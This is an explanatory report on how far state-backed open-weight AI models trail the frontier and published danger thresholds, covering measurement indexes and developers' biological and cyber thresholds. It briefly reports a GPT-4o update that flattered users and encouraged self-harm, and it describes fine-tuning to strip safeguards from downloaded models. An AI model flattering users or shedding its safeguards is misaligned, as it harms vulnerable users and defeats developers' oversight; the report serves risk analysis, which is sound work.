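# How far state-backed open AI models are from the frontier and from published danger thresholds

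## What state-backed open models are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A model is state-backed if a government owns or funds its developer, supplies the developer with computing power or promotes it as a national champion. Many models are both. Pablo Chavez, who helps keep a register of government AI projects outside the United States and China, counted 50 language-model projects up to January 2026 in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The developers of 37 projects had released their weights, 11 of them with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, and the developers of another six had promised to. Three projects were clearly closed.

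Governments want their own models for reasons of security, industry, language and culture, and because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes such a case from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. No foreign government or developer can cut off a model whose weights are already on a ministry's own servers. This permanence attracts governments to open weights, but it is also the main reason to worry about them.

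### Weights and what a release allows

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts billions of them, step by step, until the model's output fits its training text well. The trained weights "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Developers differ in how much of a model they release. Some keep it entirely to themselves. Others offer a chatbot, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. Others let people download the model's weights. Full open source also includes the training data and code. For most models that people call "open source", developers release only the weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review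 guided by more than 100 experts.

Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps for a minority language or for legal drafting. They can run it on their own machines, so that medical or state records stay on site. Researchers can study its inner workings, which an API alone does not permit. Access to the weights also lets a user remove the safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, and anyone running the model can leave them off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models for that purpose.

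Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights that August, and users have since downloaded the model more than three million times a month. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who kept a copcan still use it and post it elsewhere. Corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Staff of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, helped write the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which describes such releases as "one-directional".

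A company that hosts its own model can see how customers use it, limit their requests, notice odd patterns, ban an abuser and shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy, often without knowing that the copy exists. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that takes this into account. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company will test every model it intends to release with its server protections off, because those protections do not apply to downloaded copies.

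Hardware limits who can run an open model. The most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Smaller models are usually weaker, but far more people can run them. A July 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes laptops due that autumn that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters without an outside server.

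### Four kinds of state backing

Two organisations keep indexes of projects in "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. One of them, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, listed 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. About a third are models, and most of the rest are data centres and computing programmes. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires a project to have the stated aim of building up domestic AI as a strategic asset, make a more than trivial public contribution to computing infrastructure, models or data, and have material government support. Evidence of that support must include both a document, such as a law, a contract or a grant agreement, and a contribution, such as public money, investment by a state-owned company or an allocation of computing time.

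The market-research firm Counterpoint tries to separate "truly sovereign" models from "nationally branded" ones in its *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026). Its ranking uses 19 variables covering ownership, how the developer built the model, depth in the local language, and use, so a high rank is not evidence of high capability. Press accounts of the results need some care because they conflict. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* gives South Korea 17 percent of the world's sovereign models trained from scratch, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* gives it 17 percent of the region's.

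State backing comes in four kinds. The simplest is ownership, where a decision to publish weights is in effect a government decision. The government-owned Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), makes the Falcon models. Falcon H1 ranked first in Counterpoint's index for the first half of 2026, partly because it is built into TAMM, an app for public services. Its Arabic versions have between 3 and 34 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

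Elsewhere, a government supports a private company's model with money or computing power. The Indian company Sarvam developed its 105-billion-parameter model under the government's IndiaAI Mission, in what MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls a public-private partnership. How much the state contributes varies. For the South Korean model A.X K1, public agencies gave grants while the lead company, SK Telecom, obtained its own chips, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

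Whether Mistral, a privately owned French national champion, counts as state-backed depends largely on how much weight one gives to a government's favour. The company sells private installations of its models to European manufacturers and governments, and Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* put its annual recurring revenue at $400 million in January 2026. The French state paid about $44 million to add some 1,500 AI chips to Jean Zay, a supercomputer it owns near Paris (CNAS 2024), but that machine serves French researchers, start-ups and companies in general. Political promotion alone would not meet CNAS's test, nor would government contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI services. Counterpoint nonetheless treats Mistral as the leading developer of sovereign models in Western Europe.

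That difficulty is much greater in China, where the government has encouraged openness and private laboratories publish their models' weights. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI are all companies that have released strong open-weight models.

### The dispute over counting China

The sovereign AI indexes do not settle whether these laboratories belong in the group. CNAS leaves China out to focus on countries other than the two leaders, and Counterpoint includes it only as a benchmark. Neither choice is a finding that the Chinese state is separate from the country's AI developers.

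The case for counting these models as state-backed rests mostly on policy. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called on his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness", wording that Webster traces to a 2017 national AI plan. The Atlantic Council article states that the open tier of AI is Chinese and that this "is now policy". Beijing could also stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, so Webster concludes that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3. Z.AI has a more direct link to a public institution because it grew out of technology transfer from Tsinghua University.

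Permitting open releases is weaker than supporting them, though, and the companies have their own reasons to publish. Webster notes that an open release draws investors and talent, and it also helps a firm with too few chips, which struggles to serve many users while it trains its next model. Xi's speech was a qualified endorsement, because it also demanded security and controllability.

Policy has since moved further towards control. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export licences for the weights of the largest and highest-ranked Chinese models, and required exporters to register such transfers in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the proposal would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify the procedure for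 exports involving open-source AI. By mid-November, however, Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. It is hard to know how much of that was caution about the draft and how much was a business decision. China's government could fairly be described as favouring openness in 2025, but in late 2026 it is still deciding how much openness to allow.

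Whether Chinese models count as state-backed matters because they include the most capable open-weight models. Without them, state-backed open models are mostly small and weaker than others that anyone can already download. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that every model in the CNAS index that a national project trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models released anywhere. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

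Even if the Chinese companies can reasonably be counted as state-backed, that backing may not explain why they released their weights. If they would have done so anyway for commercial reasons, state support did little to put these very capable models into circulation.

### Trained from scratch or adapted

A country's AI model may get some of its abilities from a model that someone else built. CNAS calls a model "trained from scratch" only when the project trained new base weights. Most countries with a model project instead take an existing open-weight model, called the base model, and train it further, because this costs a fraction of a full training run. Developers may train the base model on large amounts of raw text in the national language, show it worked examples of good answers, or reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning).

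CNAS counted 21 projects training models from scratch by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Elsewhere it puts their share at about 40 percent of all model projects, but 21 of the roughly 63 it tracks is only a third. Projects that do not disclose their base model may account for the difference. Counterpoint's survey similarly found that 56 percent of sovereign models are adaptations, as Middle East AI News reported.

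Most of the base models are American. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that name a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen was nearly absent before 2025, but by mid-2026 developers had used it in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE. Consensus Drift lists Saudi Arabia's ALLaM as built on Llama, and the UAE's K2-Think, released in September 2025, as built on Qwen 2.5. Counterpoint still places ALLaM and a later version of K2 Think near the top of its sovereignty ranking, because its criteria also include government ownership, command of Arabic and public use. The base matters more for capability and danger, because an adapted model starts with capabilities that anyone could already get by downloading the base, and the national project accounts only for changes from that starting point.

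Projects that train from scratch accept weaker results in return for control, and this trade-off is sometimes worthwhile. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents. According to CNAS, the fine-tuned model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Behind the frontier, and short of danger

A state-backed model's distance behind the frontier is measured in months or in points on a test, and it changes as the frontier advances. Measuring how far the model is from being dangerous requires a fixed mark, usually a danger threshold, which is a capability level at which a developer's published policy requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. A typical example is the ability to give serious help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack.

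A model's lag behind the frontier does not determine whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose the best closed model crosses a threshold one January and a national open-weight model matches it the next. The national model is a year behind, but it is also over the threshold, and nobody can recall it. The delay may have given defenders time to repair software or prepare in other ways, but it has not made the model any less capable. An open-weight model arguably also needs a wider margin below the threshold, as Tse and colleagues maintain, because its developer cannot use monitoring or access controls to reduce the risk. A small lag is not necessarily dangerous, since an open-weight model could match the best models while they are all still below a threshold.

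## How the distance is measured

Three numbers measure how far an open-weight model is from the frontier or from a published danger threshold. All three use the model's score S on a single test or on an index that combines many tests. The first two also use its release date D.

- **Time lag** = D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least S.
- **Score gap** = B − S, where B is the score of the best model available on date D.
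- **Threshold distance** = K − S, where K is the score at which a danger threshold lies. It is positive while the model is below the threshold, and zero or negative once the model has reached it.

K is the hardest of these quantities to determine because developers mostly describe their thresholds in words. Somebody has to judge which test score corresponds to "serious help" with an attack. S has to come from a test of the dangerous skill itself, because a high score for office work and coding is weak evidence of skill in biology.

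### GLM-5.2 in June 2026

In mid-June 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released on 5 March. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which charts the lag of every open model that beat all earlier open ones, puts this time lag at about 3.4 months. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, so the score gap was 9 points.

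The two figures give different impressions. A lag of 3.4 months suggests that Z.AI was close behind, while the 9-point score gap was as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 55, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 46. The lag is measured from the day a closed model first reached 51, so it leaves out the progress closed developers have made since. The score gap includes that progress but doesn't show how long it took.

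The score gap is also less stable. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores on 16 June, just before it added GLM-5.2, the best open models scored 44, 16 points behind Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cut that gap to 9 points. Fable 5 was unavailable that week, presumably because of the US licensing order. If only available models count, GLM-5.2 was 5 points behind the best one, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. The lag is 3.4 months whether GLM-5.2 is compared with Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

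### How the two indexes are built

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best models then all score near the maximum, and the test can no longer distinguish between them. No single test can therefore be used to compare models from 2023 to 2026, so Epoch combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

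Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the main tool as item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains, the method places the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one numerical scale. In the usual form of such a model,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

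where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all these values together from a large table of results. A model gets a high ECI by doing well on benchmarks that other capable models find hard, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared, provided that other models' results link the benchmarks they did take.

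The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that absolute values mean nothing by themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. According to the *FAQ*, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length when Epoch launched the index. If that relation still held, an 8-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long.

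ECI scores also change when Epoch adds results and re-estimates all the scores. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1 scored 139.6 in Epoch's October 2025 data and 142.2 in its May 2026 data. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at 150 as a reference point for the scale, so the distance between the two shrank from 10.4 points to 7.8, although neither model had changed.

The Artificial Analysis index is a simpler measure, a weighted average of test results. Version 4.1, which gave GLM-5.2 its score of 51, had ten components. A test of professional office work had the largest weight, 20 percent, followed by a test of command-line tasks at 16 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. One of the tests compares models' work in pairs and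 gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50 percent.

Nearly all of the index is in English. Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately and leaves them out of the total, so good Arabic, Hindi or Korean adds little or nothing to a national model's score. The index is therefore a poor guide to how well such a model serves its own public, though the omission matters less for comparing general capability.

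Scores from different versions of the index are not directly comparable. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.0 in January 2026, it dropped three tests and added harder ones. The top score fell from 73 to 50, VentureBeat reported, though no model had got worse. The company has used nine versions in 2026. Even a minor update in August, which mostly changed how software graded the answers, raised scores slightly. Mistral Large 4 has 26 points on version 5.0, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, but subtracting that from GLM-5.2's 51 would not give a valid gap because the two scores come from different versions.

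Comparing models fairly over time requires scoring them all on the same version. yaroslavvb uses version 4.1, but models from 2023 score so low on the hard tests of 2026 that their order is partly noise. yaroslavvb excluded one small model, Solar Mini, because its recalculated score put it ahead of open models that were clearly stronger at the time.

### Epoch's estimates of the general lag

Epoch AI has measured the distance between the best open-weight models and the frontier twice with the ECI. In October 2025, Epoch put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and the average score gap at 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The distance varied a lot. For example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

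In the second analysis, which covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, with an interval from 7 to 11. An 8-point gap is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's trend data. At that rate, an eight-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months, which is longer than the four-month lag. Most of the difference probably comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up.

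For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To judge significance, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and re-estimated the index on each sample. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. This test is lenient, because a model that is probably somewhat weaker can still pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The four-month figure is therefore the time until an open model is plausibly level, and six months is the better figure for when it is more likely than not to be level.

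The move from three months to four also doesn't show that open models are falling further behind. The interval around the first estimate easily contains both numbers, and Epoch calculated them differently. In October it averaged the horizontal distance between two curves, one for open models and one for closed. In May it measured the lag day by day, so the lag grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared. By contrast, yaroslavvb fixes the lag on the day of release, so GLM-5.2 stays at 3.4 months.

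### Sources of error

The scores are uncertain by several points. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's open-weight model of April 2026, had an estimated ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5.5, released three days later, had an estimated ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. A difference of one or two points between models is not worth reporting. When the frontier moves at 14 points a year, an error of three points shifts the estimated lag by two or three months.

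Epoch calculates an ECI only for models with enough public benchmark results, so some models have no score. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models at the time, had none in Epoch's May data. Leaving out such models makes the open frontier look weaker than it is. Small national models may well be missing too, because few outside testers run them.

Developers can also train a model for the tests it will face, by collecting practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark or by failing to filter the benchmark's questions out of their training data. The score then rises by more than the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively than developers of closed models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also presumes that the leading Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks, because they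 want to appear constantly close behind the best closed models. He adds that it would be naive to explain their results that way, since the models are strong.

Poor hosting, by contrast, makes open models look worse than they are. Many testers rent access to an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. To save money or gain speed, hosts often quantise the weights (store each number less precisely) or write their own software for running the model, and Artificial Analysis notes that "sometimes they simply ship bugs". In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran a mathematics exam 32 times on each of several hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that the scores differed surprisingly from host to host. The performance that matters for risk is the model's performance when the official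 weights are run properly, because a capable attacker can run them that way too.

Finally, lags compare release dates, and closed developers may have a much stronger model finished months before they release it. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Some models are never released, so the distance between open models and the best existing systems is larger than any published lag, by an amount outsiders can only guess. Open developers also take some time between training and release, so adding the full 218 or 114 days to a lag would overstate the distance.

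### Public and private tests

If training for the tests inflates open models' scores, they should do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, checks this with nine public and eight private benchmarks. It puts open models roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

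For most benchmarks, the analysts marked scores at intervals of five percentage points. They then measured the time between a closed model first crossing each mark and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several marks on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, so the lag at each of those shared marks was 4.3 months. The analysis uses about 110 such lags.

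These lags tend to be longer than D − T for the same models, because an open model that improves a lot may cross several marks at once, and closed models will have crossed the lowest of them long before. For example, one lag for Kimi K2.5 was about ten months, although the model was closer to the frontier than that. The comparison between public and private tests is still valid because the analysts treated both in the same way.

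There are better reasons to doubt the factor of two. Several of the private benchmarks are not fully private, and the known leaks favour closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models on outside hosts, which can make the models less accurate. All of these would lengthen the measured lag on private tests in particular. The private and public benchmarks also cover different subjects. All three benchmarks that the analysts class as reasoning are private, so the longer lag may simply reflect open models being weaker at reasoning. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, also made the first judgement on which readings to accept, though the analysts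 overruled it in several cases.

Three of the private tests avoid most of these problems because, for each one, a single independent tester ran every model. They are METR's time horizons, the common-sense test SimpleBench, and WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The doubling is imprecise, but it is consistent with Epoch's warning that open models do worse on private benchmarks. The lag measured on public tests is probably too short. The analysts suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, though they call this speculation.

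Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. In yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. In the LessWrong analysis, the lag was smallest in January 2025, a month after that peak, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues think that any fixed set of benchmarks misleads over several years, because each test suits the models of its time. They therefore divide the history into three eras with separate tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, from the start of the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, from the start of the era of AI agents. Cloutier and colleagues say the time has halved with each era, but three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends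 on which closed model is used to mark the start of each. Another reason for caution is that they still use Fable 5 for daily work, although they write that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may beat it on their tests.

### What a constant lag means for a fixed threshold

A developer that always trails the frontier by the same time will pass every threshold that the frontier passes. Let F(t) be the best score that any closed model has reached by date t, which can rise but never fall. Suppose a trailing developer is always L months behind, so that its own best score is

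O(t) = F(t − L).

Let K be a fixed threshold, and let t\* be the first date on which the frontier reaches it. The trailing developer has reached K when F(t − L) is at least K. This is true exactly when t − L is at least t\*, so the developer first reaches K on date t\* + L.

The lag L affects only when state-backed open models reach a threshold that the frontier has already passed. If the frontier passed it in January, open models reach it in May with a lag of four months, or in January two years later with a lag of two years.

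Converting a constant score gap into a date requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is rising. A developer who always trails by G points reaches K when the frontier reaches K + G. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a developer 8 points behind reaches K about seven months after the frontier does. If the frontier rises twice as fast, the delay is half as long. If it stalls before K + G, the developer never reaches K.

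The lag may change over time. If it is 12 months when the frontier reaches the threshold and then grows by half a month every month, the developer still reaches the threshold, but after 24 months instead of 12. The developer stops improving only if the lag grows by a full month every month, and then it may never reach the threshold. To show that a national programme will stay below a threshold, one therefore has to show that its models have stopped improving, or will stop before they reach K. Showing that the programme is far behind, or even falling further behind, is not enough.

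L also has to be the lag in the skill that the threshold concerns, because lags differ between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capability, both longer than the four-month general average. Subtracting an accurate general lag from today's date can therefore still give the wrong answer about a particular danger.

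## The danger thresholds developers have published

Developers publish their danger thresholds in policies usually called frontier safety frameworks. A threshold may concern what a model could help a person do or what it could do by itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a route with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement separately, so a model can be High for one and below High for another.

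### Biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Because the baseline is 2021, a new model can reach the threshold even if people can already download an equally capable one. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI has to secure it against theft and put strong safeguards against misuse in place.

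A model reaches the Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to a new pathogen in the most dangerous class recognised by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also reaches that level if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help. OpenAI has committed to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It prioritises biological tests and uses their results for the whole biological and chemical category, so a High rating is weak evidence about chemical weapons.

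Anthropic's best-known level, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), is a set of protections that combines stronger security for the model's weights with measures to stop people using the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic later named the capabilities separately. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help for experts who want new ones. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Anthropic applied protections equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8. The company had evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic training to pursue known biological weapons, but judged it to be below CB-2.

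Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds to warn that a model is getting close to a critical level. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the CBRN alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. Google DeepMind also placed the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, below the critical level and took precautionary measures for both models. An alert is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a High rating from OpenAI.

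Consensus Drift reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, confirmed that the closed model Muse Spark crossed Meta's "high risk" level in chemistry and biology before mitigation. Wang also said that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Mitigation can bring a closed model back below that level because customers can only use the version Meta runs. People who download a model can undo much of the mitigation, so the result before mitigation is the relevant one for an open-weight release.

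OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern novices and known weapons, while OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern experts and new weapons. But each company chooses its own tests and decides how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

### Cyberattacks

In cyber, OpenAI's High level mainly concerns the volume of attacks. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the work of finding and exploiting useful software flaws. OpenAI then requires the same security and misuse protections as for biology. It also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls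 might make it harder for the company to track the model's other risks.

A model is Critical in cyber if it can do either of two things:

- find flaws that the software's makers do not know about, called zero-days, and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity and in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

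OpenAI's 2025 framework also commits the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI first had to apply that rule on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High at most. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

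OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In separate expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

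OpenAI released the model anyway, on 3 September. By then it had paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI treated Critical as a reason for delay and tighter controls, and it judged the remaining risk low enough for release. A developer that publishes weights could not rely on the same argument, because it cannot enforce any of these protections on a downloaded copy. Unless there are safeguards that keep working after a model is downloaded, an open-weight developer that adopted OpenAI's thresholds would have to withhold the weights of any High or Critical model.

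OpenAI may also change the thresholds. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching levels it had mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite could change a model's distance from a threshold even if the model stayed the same, so any distance applies only to a given version of a policy.

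Google DeepMind also has a critical capability level for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's CB levels cover only chemical and biological weapons.

### When models first crossed

The table lists the first model for which each developer activated or reported one of these levels. The ECI column gives Epoch AI's general capability score, where there is one.

| Model | Date | Level and hazard | Basis | ECI |
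|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, CBRN weapons | Precautionary | 143.4 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | Precautionary | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's High, cyber | Precautionary | 155.9 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Meta's high risk, chemistry and biology | Crossed before mitigation | 155.1 |
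| GPT-6 Astra | 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Company's finding after tests | 167 |

The first three entries are precautionary. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). Two months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

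A precautionary date therefore shows when a developer stopped being confident that its model was safe without extra protection. The capability itself may have arrived later, or earlier if the tests missed it.

So many biology ratings are precautionary because it is slow and expensive to test what matters, which is whether a model helps a novice get further in a real laboratory. Most biological tests instead have the model answer questions, from multiple-choice exams to harder problems in troubleshooting virology methods or planning laboratory work. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial that came closer to the real threat. Novices worked through laboratory tasks relevant to virology, some with the help of language models from mid-2025 and some without. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, although the assisted novices seemed to do somewhat better on certain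 steps.

That result does not settle whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent was over the threshold. Few participants in either group completed the full procedure, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The trial does show that a beginner can achieve less with a model than its high score on biology questions suggests. Current models are much stronger than those in the trial.

Cyber capability is easier to demonstrate. A working attack on a real browser is direct evidence of the skill that OpenAI's threshold describes, and testers can produce one without hurting anybody. The finding on Astra is therefore firmer than the ratings above it in the table, though OpenAI was assessing its own model.

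### How far a general score can stand in for a threshold

Epoch AI's scores can be used to estimate K, the score at which a threshold lies, but only roughly. One could put OpenAI's High cyber level at about 156, because GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.9, and the biological threshold for novices at about 143, the score of Claude Opus 4. Other models in Epoch's data show how imprecise both estimates are.

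OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 147.3 and came out five weeks before Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July, with ChatGPT agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, higher than Muse Spark, yet Google DeepMind placed it below the company's critical level for CBRN weapons, while Muse Spark crossed Meta's high-risk level. The companies' different definitions, tests and degrees of caution probably explain much of this, and differences in the models' knowledge of biology may explain the rest.

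The cyber mark is no more precise. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had an ECI of 153.7, with an interval from 150.9 to 161.2. The interval for GPT-5.3-Codex ran from 153.1 to 164.2. The two models are barely distinguishable on this general scale, although GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to which OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards. Astra's score of 167 comes from a later edition of the index, so its distance from the others is also approximate.

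A more basic problem is that the ECI combines benchmarks of many skills, and a developer can change a dangerous skill without changing the others much. Marshall and colleagues suggest keeping a narrow set of the most dangerous biological material out of training data. A model trained that way might have nearly the same ECI as before but be less useful to an attacker. Extra training on finding software flaws might also leave the ECI nearly unchanged, but it would make the model more useful to an attacker.

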